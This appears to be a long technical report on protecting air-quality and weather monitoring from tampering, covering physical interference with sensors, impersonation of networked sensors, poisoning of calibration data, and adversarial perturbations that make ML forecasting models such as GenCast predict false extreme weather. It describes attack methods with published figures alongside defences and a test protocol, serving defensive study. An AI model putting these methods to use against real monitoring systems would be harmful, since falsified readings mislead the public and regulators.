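| Stage | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| True level, on average | 5 ppb | 15 ppb |
| Soon after heating begins | About +15 ppb | +11 ppb |
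| While heating continues | About −1 ppb | Small negative shift |
| Soon after heating stops | About −15 ppb | −9 ppb |

Morand and colleagues blame the failed correction on the thermometer, which stayed at about 26 °C throughout the indoor test. Their results suggest that the correction also failed because the formula has no term for how fast the temperature changes. The large shifts occurred while the cell's temperature was changing. Once it had settled, the error was only about 1 ppb, although a bare thermometer exposed to the same heat had warmed by about 14 °C. A thermometer attached to the cell would have revealed the heating, but using its reading in the same formula would probably not have removed the large shifts.

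The effect on official figures would be small. Even if the 15 ppb peak lasted two minutes, it would raise an hourly average by only 0.5 ppb, and the negative peak would cancel much of that if the heating stopped within the same hour. The method is a greater threat to a system that acts on single readings, such as a factory alarm. Indoors, the negative peak would have taken the reading to about −10 ppb, which is easy to flag because a concentration can't be negative. Software that replaces negative values with zero would hide this evidence of tampering.

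Morand and colleagues call the attack long-range and say that a stronger heat source would work from further away, but they report results only from 30 cm. They tested one device and took their reference readings from another compact, inexpensive sensor. They ignored the cell's auxiliary electrode, so a sensor that uses it to correct for the weather might respond differently.

### Choosing protections

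Most of the recorded tampering required no knowledge of a model. The people who blocked an inlet with cotton or sprayed the air around it needed to know only where the instrument was and which way its reading should move. If someone did falsify the Paris readings, the only other thing they needed to know was the betting rule. The record probably over-represents crude methods, because ice on a wall and a five-degree jump are easy to notice, while someone who lowered a monitor's readings by 5% might never be detected. Even so, basic physical security would have made most of the recorded acts harder.

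The costs below are a rough ranking, because prices depend on the site and the instrument:

| Protection | Cost | What it stops or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siting and access control | Low to moderate | Passers-by who want to touch or heat the instrument | Insiders with keys, spraying from outside |
| Second thermometer | Low | Heating of one part of the device | Heat that warms both thermometers, blocked inlets, water |
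| Cameras | Moderate | Who came near the station, and when | Anything out of view, or anyone who controls the recordings |
| Shielding with a fan | Moderate, plus extra power | Heat aimed at the gas cell alone | Air that someone has cleaned or polluted around the device |
| Duplicate instruments | Low for cheap sensors, high for reference instruments | Interference with one of them | Interference that reaches both |
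| Independent custody | High and continuing | Officials or companies judged by their own readings | Outsiders, and a corrupt custodian |

Mounting a sensor out of easy reach is often the cheapest way to protect it. India's siting rules already put air monitors 3 to 10 metres above the ground. Weather services can't do this with thermometers, which normally stand about 1.25 to 2 metres up so that readings from different stations are comparable. A station like the one in Paris therefore needs distance from the road and a fence that nobody can reach over.

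Keeping a station's location secret is a poor way to protect it. Wang Gengchen recommended publishing the locations so that residents can report suspicious behaviour. This also helps attackers, but the cases suggest that openness is better overall. Photographs of the icy building drew attention to the spraying in Shizuishan, and weather enthusiasts could question the Paris readings because the data were public.

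Cameras help only if the suspects can't access the recordings. In Xi'an, the officials who tampered with the sensors also removed the tapes. The video should go directly to someone outside the organisation that runs the station, and the camera has to cover the surrounding street as well as the door.

Morand and colleagues recommend shielding the cell and thermometer together and using a small fan to blow air past both, so that heat aimed at one also affects the other. They warn that this increases the sensor's cost and power consumption and makes it much slower to respond to brief pollution events. For an operator who wants to catch short leaks, a second thermometer attached to the cell may be the better choice. Sunlight and warm electronics also cause small differences between two thermometers, so the operator should record the normal range before setting an alarm.

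Duplicate instruments protect best when they are far enough apart that one person can't interfere with both at once. Two analysers that share an inlet would both have measured air filtered through the cotton. With three separate stations, taking the median of their readings gives further protection. If one false reading is 22 °C and the others are 18 °C, the mean is 19.3 °C but the median is still 18 °C, so an attacker would have to falsify the readings at two stations to change the result.

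A betting company can use the same approach in its rules by settling contracts on the median of several stations and holding payouts until the weather service has checked the data. This costs less than guarding a thermometer. Gil reports that Kalshi now uses data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather markets. Verification makes tampering harder only if the data for each place come from more than one instrument.

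Independent custody guards against officials with keys, who can get past a fence and tamper with every instrument inside it, including duplicates. China tried this through central control. In Delhi, a city body runs most of the stations that people use to judge the city government, so an outside custodian would also help an honest government by making accusations of tampering easier to refute. For a monitor on a factory fence, the regulator can hire the maintenance contractor and bill the factory.

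An operator with forty sensors on lampposts can't afford a camera and a custodian for each. Protecting the reference station first makes more sense, because interference there during a co-location would put the same error into every sensor calibrated against it. The operator can also mount the sensors out of reach, put a second thermometer in each, and install a few duplicate sensors at the sites where somebody has the most to gain from a false reading.

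## Protecting the data path and the training set from fabricated readings

A fence around a sensor doesn't protect its readings on their way to the server and the public map. Someone who can't get near the sensor may still be able to send false readings that appear to come from it.

Suppose an operator receives the message "sensor 17, 62 µg/m³", and sensor 17 was installed on a main road to measure particles. Before trusting the reading, the operator needs evidence that sensor 17 sent the message, that nobody changed the 62 on the way, that the message is new, and that the sensor has not been moved, for example to a park two streets away. The message must be new because a copy recorded on a quiet Sunday and sent again on Monday would be genuine but out of date.

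### Impersonating sensors on a public map

One of the most popular low-cost air-monitoring networks once failed on nearly all of these points. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) examined it in *On the Security and Data Integrity of Low-Cost Sensor Networks*, calling it a.com to protect the real network. They believed theirs was the first security analysis of such a network, and they experimented only on sensors they had bought.

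The sensors sent their readings unencrypted, and the server could not tell whether anyone had altered them. It identified each sensor by its MAC address, a hardware number that a wireless device reveals to anyone listening nearby, so the address could not prove that a reading came from that sensor. The server's replies also confirmed which addresses belonged to real sensors and where those sensors were.

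In one experiment, researchers altered a sensor's messages on their way to the server. The air was clean, with an air quality index of about 0, but the public map showed a steady 151, the start of the "unhealthy" category on the US scale. None of the genuine readings reached the server, so the record contained nothing to compare with the false ones.

In another attack, a computer program posed as the sensor while the real one kept reporting. The server averaged the two streams, so the map at first showed a jagged line below the attacker's target of 151. The line settled at 151 once the program sent messages more often than the real sensor did.

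Counting reports would have exposed the impersonation. The real sensor reported about every 80 seconds, or seven or eight times in ten minutes, so if a server receives 15 or more reports in that time, two senders are probably using one name. Counting would not have revealed the altered messages, because the number of messages stayed the same.

The company had one safeguard, which was to require owners to give the email address used to buy a sensor before putting it on the map. This made it harder for a stranger to register a sensor but did not stop anyone from sending false data in the name of a sensor already on the map. Luo and colleagues estimated from the server's response times that someone could identify every sensor in the worldwide network in less than a day, for about $1,000 in rented computing. They did not carry out the full search.

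The researchers reported the flaws to the company and said they were working with it to fix them, so their results describe the system as it was in 2018.

### Whether such flaws persist

Three years later, Ihita, Viswanadh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in a network of 30 particle sensors in Hyderabad, India (*Security Analysis of Large Scale IoT Network for Pollution Monitoring*, 2021). The sensors used campus Wi-Fi, 4G hotspots or built-in SIM cards, and none of these links verified which device had sent a reading. On the campus Wi-Fi, the researchers connected another device under a sensor's identity.

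The hotspot link encrypted its messages, which kept outsiders from reading or changing them, but the hotspots still had their default passwords. The researchers could also disconnect sensors that used Wi-Fi or a hotspot, leaving gaps in the data. They report that the network's managers adopted all their suggestions, so at least some of these flaws can be fixed in a network already in use.

More recent evidence is indirect. *Secure and Trusted Crowdsensing for Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2025) reviews ten systems that collect environmental data from the public's devices, vehicles or homes, and finds that only three of the publications about them discuss security. The omission suggests that security was rarely a priority, although some systems may have protections that their developers didn't write about. None of these studies measures how many networks now in service have the flaws found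 in a.com, so a buyer who wants to know whether a network has them would need to ask the supplier or commission a test.

Official guidance already covers the basic security measures. The NSW Government's *Cybersecurity for smart air quality monitoring networks* (2024), a checklist for local councils in New South Wales, Australia, recommends using encryption and digital certificates for devices, replacing default passwords, and updating software regularly. The UK government's *Connected places cyber security principles 101* also covers air quality and flood sensors. This guidance does not show whether councils have followed it.

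### What keys and signatures can prove

A device can prove its identity with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device. The device uses this key to calculate a signature from the whole message. The server checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to produce signatures. If someone changes a reading from 62 to 12, the signature no longer matches the message, so the server rejects it.

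Each signed message includes a running number so that the server can reject replays. Once the server has accepted message 5,204 from sensor 17, it refuses any later message from that sensor with the same number or a lower one. Every sensor needs its own key, so that a thief who extracts one key can impersonate only one sensor.

TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts each message and reveals any alteration in transit. Normally only the server proves its identity, but Luo and colleagues recommend that the sensor do so too. TLS protection ends at the server, but an operator who also stores each signed message can check years later whether anyone has edited the database.

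Ihita and colleagues warn that stronger encryption uses more power and slows communication, which matters most for battery-powered sensors.

The key is only as safe as the device that holds it. Protected hardware stores the key where ordinary software can't read it, and secure boot stops the device from starting if someone has changed its program. *Unleashing IoT Security* (2023), a set of tests for connected devices, also checks whether software updates carry a valid signature and whether an attacker could reinstall an older version. *A Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Air Quality Monitoring System* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a network near downtown Orlando with hardware-based security but gives no test results. *DePIN* (2024), on networks that pay people to run sensors, warns that physical access can defeat all software protections and that requiring special hardware limits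 how large a network can grow.

Secure boot may also fail to protect a sensor's calibration data, which matters most for accuracy. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of laser-ranging sensors, notes that signatures typically cover a device's main program but not its calibration tables. If an air sensor has the same gap, someone could change its calibration formula and make every reading wrong without invalidating any signature.

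A sensor's location is harder to prove than its identity. Luo and colleagues consider a satellite positioning module, but an attacker could replace it and it may not work indoors. They prefer to have the device report which Wi-Fi networks are nearby, with its IP address as a rough cross-check. An occasional site visit is slower but also shows whether someone has moved the sensor behind a hedge.

Audit logs help investigators after something has gone wrong. Under the NSW checklist, operators should record the date, time and source of all remote access. It also makes sense to log every change to a reading, a calibration or a sensor's listed position, and to store the log where the people who can make those changes can't edit it.

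These measures do not ensure that a reading is accurate. A sensor with a blocked inlet produces correctly signed false readings, and so does one that its owner has deliberately put in an unsuitable place.

### Many false sensors with one owner

Someone who can't impersonate existing sensors may register new ones, either real devices in misleading places or programs that imitate devices. *DePIN* describes both, and payment for data gives people a reason to try them even if they don't care about pollution figures.

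How much damage the false sensors do depends on how the operator combines the readings. Suppose ten honest sensors read 60 µg/m³ and a single owner's false sensors all report 10:

| False sensors | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 48.5 | 60 |
| 9 | 36.3 | 60 |
| 10 | 35 | 35 |
| 11 | 33.8 | 10 |

Three false sensors lower the mean by 11.5 µg/m³ but leave the median unchanged. The median fails completely once false sensors outnumber genuine ones.

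Real readings vary, which makes the median less robust than the table suggests. If the ten honest sensors read 42, 46, 50 and so on up to 78, their mean and median are still 60. Adding three false readings of either 10 or 45 lowers the median to 54, but the readings of 45 would look quite ordinary.

If a map estimates each street from the sensors closest to it, three false sensors can outweigh two genuine ones there, even if most sensors in the city are genuine.

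The operator can reduce this risk by limiting the influence of each owner. If the three false sensors count as one, the mean falls only to 55.5. The limit works only if an owner can't easily register under several names. *AirChain* (2024), a design for an open air quality network, issues keys to participants solely so that its managers can trace and remove malicious devices. Removal achieves little if the same person can quickly get a new key. The operator can make extra identities harder to exploit by asking for proof of purchase, or by waiting a few weeks before a new sensor counts towards the map, but these rules also discourage some honest volunteers.

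### When a network learns from its own readings

False readings do more lasting harm if the operator uses them to train or recalibrate a model. Suppose an operator owns ten genuine sensors and also receives fabricated readings from three outside sensors. Each month, the operator shifts its own sensors to match the mean of all 13, assuming that errors cancel out. The true level is 60 µg/m³ at every recalibration, and the outside sensors always report 10 µg/m³.

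The first recalibration lowers the genuine sensors' readings to 48.5. The next mean combines ten readings of 48.5 with three of 10, so the second recalibration lowers them to 39.6, and the third to 32.8. If the operator then removes the false sensors, the genuine ones still read 32.8, because the error is now in their calibration. Matching the median instead of the mean, or using a single trustworthy reference instrument, would have avoided the problem here.

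More elaborate systems use "truth discovery", which gives more weight to sources that agree with the consensus. A simple version starts from the mean, 48.5, and weights each reading by one over the square of its distance from it. The honest readings are 11.5 away and the false ones 38.5 away, so each honest reading counts about 11 times as much as a false one. The weighted mean is 58.7, and a second round brings it to 60.0. But with eleven false sensors, the same procedure moves towards 10.

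An attacker can also learn to send false reports that the system still treats as reliable. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an attack by Li and colleagues on TruthFinder, a truth-discovery system. The attackers knew only what their own devices had measured and what the system published. A learning program used the results of earlier attempts to make their false reports more effective while keeping them hidden. It outperformed the two attacks it was compared with and improved over repeated attempts.

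The survey gives the result as the program's reward, not as an error in a physical quantity, so it doesn't show how far such an attack could shift a pollution estimate. Luo and colleagues' experiments have a physical scale, but they changed a map rather than a model. It is therefore uncertain how far poisoning would distort the calibration of a real air-monitoring network.

As a precaution, an operator can recalibrate only from sensors that staff have recently checked. The operator can also record which devices contributed to each version of the model, so that it can be retrained without a device that later proves false. The data for testing a new version should come from reference instruments, not the open network. Otherwise the same false readings could be in both the training and the test data, and the poisoned model would score well.

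### Quality control of citizen weather stations

Weather researchers have long experience of filtering data from privately owned instruments. Owners share readings from tens of thousands of stations, many of them in full sun, against a warm wall or indoors. The researchers' checks are designed to find mistakes, but they also catch careless fabrication.

*CrowdQC+* (2021) describes a free program that checks air temperatures without any official station for comparison. It applies five main checks in order. The last column below gives genuine data that each rule could remove:

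| Check | What it is meant to remove | Genuine data at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identical coordinates | Stations with an automatically assigned position | Two stations that share an address |
| Comparison with the whole city, hour by hour | Sensors in the sun or indoors | An extreme in one unusual spot |
| More than 20% of values rejected by the previous check | Stations with frequent errors | A station in a persistently unusual place |
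| Weak correlation with the city's median | Indoor stations | A site with a different daily cycle |
| Comparison with neighbours within 3 km | Single values that are too high, mostly because of sunshine | A local hot spot, or a station with fewer than five neighbours |

*Citizen weather stations quality checks*, part of the documentation for the weather-data software Meteora, says that many stations of one popular brand report exactly the same location, probably because the system estimated it from the owner's internet address. In Amsterdam, the coordinate check alone removed 30% of the data. Some of the city's stations reported about 0 °C or −20 °C all year, probably because they were in refrigerators or cold stores.

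The full procedure, which also drops stations with too many gaps, kept roughly 20% of the raw data in Amsterdam and nearly 30% in Toulouse. An earlier version of the program kept 41% and 55%, with somewhat larger errors. After the main checks, the citizen stations were still about 0.5 °C warmer than professional ones in Amsterdam and 0.8 °C warmer in Toulouse. Part of that difference may be real, because people tend to put their stations close to buildings.

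The UK's Met Office uses software that compares each private weather station's readings with those of a nearby official station over 72 hours, and rejects private stations whose difference is too large or too variable. *Examination of a 'bias correction scheme' as a QC tool for PWS* (Norwood-Brown and Molyneux, 2022) tested this method on a line of thunderstorms that crossed Cambridge in August 2020, to see whether it would mistake real, rapid changes for errors.

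Most of the 51 temperature stations agreed to within about 1 °C, and only three or four clearly stood apart. The pressure readings that passed the software's checks still showed a sharp dip as the storm arrived, at slightly different times across the area, so the researchers could infer the storm's direction. They consider it acceptable to reject about 20% of observations. The software rejected too many wind readings to be useful, because few gardens have a suitable place for a wind gauge. These results come from a single storm over flat land.

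In earlier checks, the same software made no allowance for terrain, so it rejected correct readings from a genuine station that the Met Office itself runs to measure mountain conditions. It can also accept wrong readings. Norwood-Brown and Molyneux say that a 1 °C error from a nearby warm wall is almost impossible to distinguish from a naturally warmer spot, and that errors of up to 2 °C sometimes passed. A cautious forger could keep fabricated readings within the same margin.

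The neighbour check in *CrowdQC+* has another weakness against deliberate fraud, because it relies on most neighbours sending genuine readings. Six false stations close together would each have the five neighbours that the rule requires. If their temperatures were plausible for the city, they could pass every check, while a single genuine station among them might fail.

Pollution varies more sharply over short distances than temperature does, so the risk of deleting a true extreme is greater for air sensors. If ten sensors read 60 µg/m³ and one beside a burning warehouse reads 300, a neighbour check would delete the one reading that shows the smoke. That reading would also be missing from the training data, as Delhi's worst hours at Diwali were because of the 1,000 µg/m³ limit. The operator can instead keep every raw reading, mark the doubtful ones and leave them out of automatic recalibration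 until someone has checked them.

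## Testing the model against small changes designed to mislead it

Quality control has to accept small errors because working instruments produce them all the time. An attacker can make adversarial perturbations small enough to pass these checks and still mislead a model that handles ordinary noise well. Unlike poisoned training data, these perturbations do not change the model.

### Why coordinated changes add up

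Take a linear model that multiplies each of its 1,000 inputs by 0.01 and adds up the results. If each input has an independent random error of typical size e, most of the errors cancel out, and the output is typically off by:

0.01 × √1,000 × e ≈ 0.3e

If an attacker instead raises every input by e, nothing cancels:

0.01 × 1,000 × e = 10e

The individual changes are the same size in both cases, but coordinating them makes the effect about 32 times as large. With equal weights, this factor is the square root of the number of inputs. It is about 1.7 for a gas-sensor formula with three inputs and about 3,200 for a satellite or weather model with 10 million.

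Satellite and weather models are nonlinear, but they usually respond almost linearly to very small changes in their inputs. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how strongly each input affects the output, and in which direction.

The attack above raises the average input by e, so a check on the average would catch it. If half of the weights are −0.01 instead, the attacker can lower the inputs with negative weights by e and raise the others by e. This still moves the output by 10e but leaves the average unchanged.

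### The attack on GenCast

Google's GenCast forecasts the weather from two grids that describe the atmosphere at times 12 hours apart. At a resolution of one degree, each grid has 65,160 points and more than 5 million values. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) looks for small changes to these grids that would make GenCast forecast extreme weather that isn't coming, or miss extreme weather that is.

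They assumed an attacker with white-box access who controls the data from one polar-orbiting satellite. This could be the satellite's operator or someone who has broken into its systems. They also assumed that the attacker can add only a little noise to the grid, with no overall bias, because many other instruments contribute to the same values. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise A(f(X₁ + δ₁, X₂ + δ₂)), where the changes to each variable have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of at most ε

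X₁ and X₂ are the two grids, δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to them, and f is the resulting forecast for two days later. A measures how far that forecast is from the one the attacker wants. To fake a storm over London, for example, the attacker could set A to the negative of the lowest wind speed forecast around the city, so that minimising A makes the forecast wind stronger.

GenCast starts each forecast from random noise, so it can produce different forecasts from the same grids. The changes have to work for most of these forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues judged each attack by the median of five forecasts.

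They drew 100 cities at random from the 1,000 most populous urban areas and picked a random time in 2022 for each. They then tried to produce extreme wind, heat and rain there by changing the grids two days earlier. A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than a worldwide threshold based on the 99th percentile of yearly maxima.

| Target | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average change with 0.25% added noise, the cap | Attacks detected |
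|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 12-hour average | About 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | Below 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

A forecaster would probably question a sudden rise of 25 °C. A change just large enough to trigger a warning would be more convincing and would need less noise.

Imgrund and colleagues also hid real events, changing the grids two and a half days before each event's peak. They removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast and moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. When they hid the European heatwave of 2006, the altered forecast gave 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which would have looked odd in summer. They suggest that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a specific temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

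The detection rates come from a test that favours the defender. It assumes that the normal amount of error in the grid is constant and exactly known, then checks whether the total error is higher than expected. The rates apply to attacks with just enough noise to produce an extreme forecast, not to attacks at the 0.25% cap. Two earlier attack methods needed more noise, and the same test detected over 95% of those attacks in most cases. The test measures only the amount of noise, so a detector that looked for patterns GenCast is especially sensitive to might do better.

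### What the 0.1% refers to

The experiments allowed changes to every value in the grid and limited the size of those changes. According to the paper's abstract, however, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, which suggests that an attacker would alter only one reading in a thousand.

The table gives the added noise as a percentage of the background error, which is the difference between a short forecast and the analysis that follows it. If the background error for temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C, a cap of 0.25% limits the added noise to a standard deviation of 0.0025 °C.

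The two descriptions require different defences. If an attacker altered one reading in a thousand, the operator could look for the few bad readings and rely on the others. In the attack Imgrund and colleagues tested, any value may be slightly wrong, and no single change is large enough to notice.

They use a rough calculation to link the cap to a single satellite. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's analyses, so an average one accounts for more than 1% of the total observation error, and they chose 0.25% to be cautious. A polar-orbiting satellite also passes over the whole Earth in about 12 hours. One satellite could therefore plausibly introduce this much noise, but the calculation doesn't show that its data could produce the exact pattern the attack requires.

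### Two attacks on smaller regions

In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to move the forecast at one place to a chosen value without changing it elsewhere. They also wanted the altered inputs to stay close to the originals and keep their natural patterns in space and time. Their method puts most of the change into fine local detail, which affects those patterns less than a change over a wide area would.

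The researchers attacked two models. The first, CLCRN, forecasts daily temperature or rain at 1,320 grid points over North America. The second was a version of NVIDIA's global model FourCastNet that they had adapted to forecast one variable at a time on a coarse grid of 2,048 points. In the temperature attacks, they aimed to change the forecast by 9 to 10 °C.

The table compares FABLE with ALA, an earlier method for attacking renewable-energy forecasts, and with the best of several random changes. All figures are in standardised units, and lower figures are better for the attacker.

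| Model and variable | Method | Error at the target | Error elsewhere | Change to the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet, temperature | FABLE | 3.0 | 21.6 | 0.009 |
| FourCastNet, temperature | ALA | 0.6 | 14.5 | 0.021 |
| FourCastNet, temperature | Random noise | 37.6 | 6,237 | 0.171 |
| CLCRN, rain | FABLE | 69.4 | 60.9 | 0.045 |
| CLCRN, rain | ALA | 63.0 | 146.8 | 0.126 |
| CLCRN, rain | Random noise | 69.0 | 5,143 | 0.927 |

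For temperature, both designed attacks, ALA and FABLE, came far closer to the target than random noise did. For rain, FABLE came no closer to the target than random noise, though it disturbed the rest of the forecast much less. Deng and colleagues say that FABLE consistently causes smaller errors elsewhere, but ALA's were smaller in the FourCastNet temperature test.

The last column appears to be an average per input value. One unit of temperature in the FourCastNet test is about 21 °C, so FABLE changed the inputs by about 0.2 °C on average. The only hard limit on any single value was 2.5 units, or about 53 °C, which is far looser than a weather centre would accept.

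Deng and colleagues also tried three general anomaly detectors on the FourCastNet temperature inputs. The most sensitive, Isolation Forest, flagged 95% of the inputs altered by FABLE, but only 65% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, Isolation Forest also flagged about half of the clean ones. At that rate, a centre that produces four forecasts a day would get about two false alarms daily.

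In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called WAAPO to attack FourCastNet on a much finer grid of about a million points, with 20 variables at each. They counted an attack as successful if it made the 24-hour forecast resemble the conditions expected after 120 hours. Changing only the surface temperature brought the forecast close to that target. When they also restricted the changes to part of South America, the forecast there shifted but didn't match the target, possibly because the model mixes information from neighbouring areas.

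Arif and colleagues call the changes imperceptible because they were smaller overall than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The overall change was 0.565 times the noise for the temperature-only attack and 0.105 times for the regional one. But the noise was spread over all 20 variables, while the attack was concentrated in one. Within temperature alone, the change was 0.565 × √20, or about 2.5 times the noise. In the South American patch, it was about twice the noise.

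The noise was also large, at 0.3 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is about 21 °C, as in Deng and colleagues' data, the noise was about 6 °C, and the temperature-only attack typically changed the inputs by 16 °C. WAAPO is therefore good evidence that FourCastNet is more sensitive to designed changes than to random ones, but weak evidence that an attacker could go unnoticed.

### From the model's grid to real observations

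All three attacks depend on white-box access, which is often realistic because developers have published the parameters of GenCast, GraphCast, FourCastNet and other leading models. Without the parameters, an attacker would normally have to try many inputs and watch the results. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 attempts would take about 500 days on a system that issues a forecast every 12 hours. An attacker could instead train a copy of the model from its published forecasts, but that would also be slow.

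A bigger gap is that all three studies changed the finished grid. A real attacker who controls a satellite or weather station can change only the raw observations, which then go through quality control and data assimilation.

A simplified example shows what happens to one false observation. Suppose a short forecast gives 10 °C for a location, with a typical error of 1 °C, and an instrument there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C. Assimilation gives more weight to the more accurate value:

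weight of the observation = 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

analysis = 10 + 0.2 × (12 − 10) = 10.4 °C

If an attacker adds 0.5 °C to the reading, the analysis rises by 0.1 °C. If ten other instruments of the same kind were at that location, all unaltered, it would rise by about 0.03 °C. Quality control would probably not reject the false reading, since the forecast and the instrument commonly differ by 2 °C or more.

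The attack on GenCast needed changes far smaller than 0.03 °C, so an attacker would find it harder to produce the right pattern of changes than to make them large enough. Assimilation spreads the influence of each observation over neighbouring grid points and related variables, so the attacker can't set each of the 5 million values separately. The attacker would also have to choose the false observations before the weather centre had produced the analysis they were meant to alter.

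Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they attacked the grid rather than the observations. They reply that their noise limit is conservative and that the test for detecting the attack assumed an unusually well-informed defender. Both points concern the size of the changes, so neither addresses the objection about the pattern.

Repeated forecasting could make an attack harder or easier. Weather centres keep issuing new forecasts, so a false storm has to reappear in each one until somebody acts on it. But each analysis builds on the previous short-range forecast, so small changes might accumulate over several days. Imgrund and colleagues leave this question to future work.

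Even an attacker who controls the whole grid may be unable to produce some forecasts. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes attempts to shift the cyclone tracks that GraphCast forecasts. A false forecast may give the desired track even though no feasible change to GraphCast's two input grids would produce that forecast.

Assimilation is less of an obstacle to attacks on models that take in observations directly, as WeatherNext 3 does in part and Aardvark Weather aims to do entirely. An attacker with white-box access to such a model could calculate changes to the observations themselves, though quality control might still reject them. In 2025, Imgrund and colleagues described NOAA (the US weather agency) and ECMWF as preparing to adopt learned models, and recommended delaying large-scale use unless the data sources can be fully trusted. For models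 that start from an analysis, this recommendation goes further than their evidence, because they didn't test whether the attack survives assimilation.

Attackers have reached a weather agency's systems before. Arif and colleagues cite a September 2014 cyberattack on NOAA that compromised four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite image feeds. An interrupted feed is much easier to notice than slightly altered images.

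### Artificial fog in satellite images

Small changes to individual pixels often disappear when software compresses or smooths an image, so researchers have tried larger changes that look natural. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) proposed adding artificial clouds, using a method that doesn't need access to the model's parameters.

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, do something similar with fog. Their method, FogFool, blends a computer-generated fog pattern into an image and adjusts the pattern until a model gives the image the wrong label. The blending works like this:

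new pixel = b × fog + (1 − b) × original pixel

Here b is the strength of the fog. If a patch of dark forest has a brightness of 0.3, the fog has a brightness of 0.9, and b is 0.2, the patch's new brightness is 0.42. That is a large change for a pixel, but a person looking at the image might see only thin fog.

On two benchmark datasets of overhead images, FogFool made the attacked model choose a particular wrong label 97.67% and 99.93% of the time. Fog designed for one model also misled others, up to 83.74% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the fog's broad, smooth shapes, which affect features that many models share. They also report that the fog withstands compression and filtering better than changes to individual pixels do.

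FogFool adds fog to a digital image. Nobody can arrange real fog in a calculated pattern, so an attacker would need access to the image somewhere between the satellite and the model. A digital signature made when the ground station received the image would reveal any later change. The operator could also check whether another satellite or a nearby weather station recorded fog at that time.

Fog can cause a model to make errors even without an attacker. A tester should therefore compare fog whose pattern was calculated to mislead the model with random fog of the same thickness, to measure how many of the errors come from the pattern. The random fog also tests how the model performs in ordinary bad weather.

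### Attacks designed on a different model

An attacker without access to the real model can use a substitute to design changes that may also work on the original. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues tested this in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, using temperature, humidity, gas and air quality data from a test set-up that imitates an industrial clean room. Six models had to detect anomalies such as high temperature or degraded air quality.

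The researchers assumed that the attacker had the training and test data but didn't know the models. They trained a small neural network as a substitute, used it to design altered readings, and tested the six models on them. The table shows the share of anomalies that each model detected under one of the four attacks the researchers tried. They considered attack strengths above 0.3 usually too conspicuous for a stealthy attack.

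| Model | No attack | Strength 0.11 | Strength 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 97.8% | 94.0% | 85.1% |
| XGBoost | 97.0% | 88.1% | 81.3% |
| LightGBM | 96.3% | 89.6% | 85.1% |
| Random forest | 95.5% | 90.3% | 84.3% |
| Smaller neural network | 58.2% | 56.7% | 56.0% |
| Deep neural network | 47.8% | 47.8% | 47.0% |

The first four models, all based on decision trees, lost 11 to 16 percentage points at an attack strength of 0.31, while the neural networks lost very little. But the neural networks already missed about half of the anomalies before the attack, so the tree-based models were still much better under attack. Meskini and colleagues compared the attacks with clean data, not with random changes of the same size, so some of the loss may come from ordinary sensitivity to noise.

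They also tried to protect the models by simplifying the readings first to remove the attacker's changes. This mostly made performance worse. Without simplification, CatBoost's F1 score averaged 0.91 across the attack strengths. Mild rounding lowered it to 0.87, rounding to 16 levels to about 0.60, and averaging over three seconds to 0.27. Sorting the values into equal-width bins lowered it to 0.02, which suggests that the model needed retraining on binned data.

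Operators can also use simplification to detect attacks, by comparing a model's output before and after it. With 16 levels, this method had an F1 score of about 0.79 for XGBoost but only 0.14 for the random forest. Separate detectors trained on examples of altered readings did much better and also detected attacks absent from their training data. This is encouraging, but detecting an unfamiliar attack is easier than resisting an attacker who knows about the detector.

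### A test protocol

A developer can combine the useful parts of these studies into one test. The test should run on a separate copy of the system so that no false forecast or map reaches the public.

1. Take the limits from the threat model. State which inputs the attacker can reach and how far each can change before quality control rejects it, in physical units. For a temperature map based on private weather stations, this might be five neighbouring stations and 1 °C each.
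2. Apply many random changes of the same size to the same inputs. Record both the typical effect and the largest one.
3. Design an attack with white-box access to find the worst case. Then design one on a substitute model to estimate what an outsider could do.
4. Send the altered data through the whole chain, including quality control and any calibration or assimilation, instead of inserting it just before the model.
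5. Add the defence and repeat the test with an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs changes to get past it.
6. Publish the error on clean data with and without the defence, along with the number of false alarms and the extra computing time.

The model with 1,000 inputs shows why the fifth step is necessary. Suppose the developer rounds every input to the nearest whole number, and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. Without rounding, the attacker can move the output by 10 × 0.1, or 1. With rounding, most of the changes vanish. But if the inputs are spread evenly between whole numbers, about 100 of them are close enough to a rounding boundary for a change of 0.1 to push them over it. Each of these then jumps by a full unit:

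100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1

The output moves just as far as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can change only those 100 inputs and leave the other 900 alone, which makes the attack harder to detect.

The sixth step matters because a defence affects the output every day, even though attacks may be rare. Suppose a defence reduces a pollution map's error during an attack from 40 to 15 µg/m³, but raises its error on clean data from 4 to 6 µg/m³. The defence lowers the average error only if the map is under attack more than about 7% of the time. If attacks are rarer than that, an operator might still want the defence because a single false alert would do great harm, or might switch it on only when there is reason to suspect an attack.

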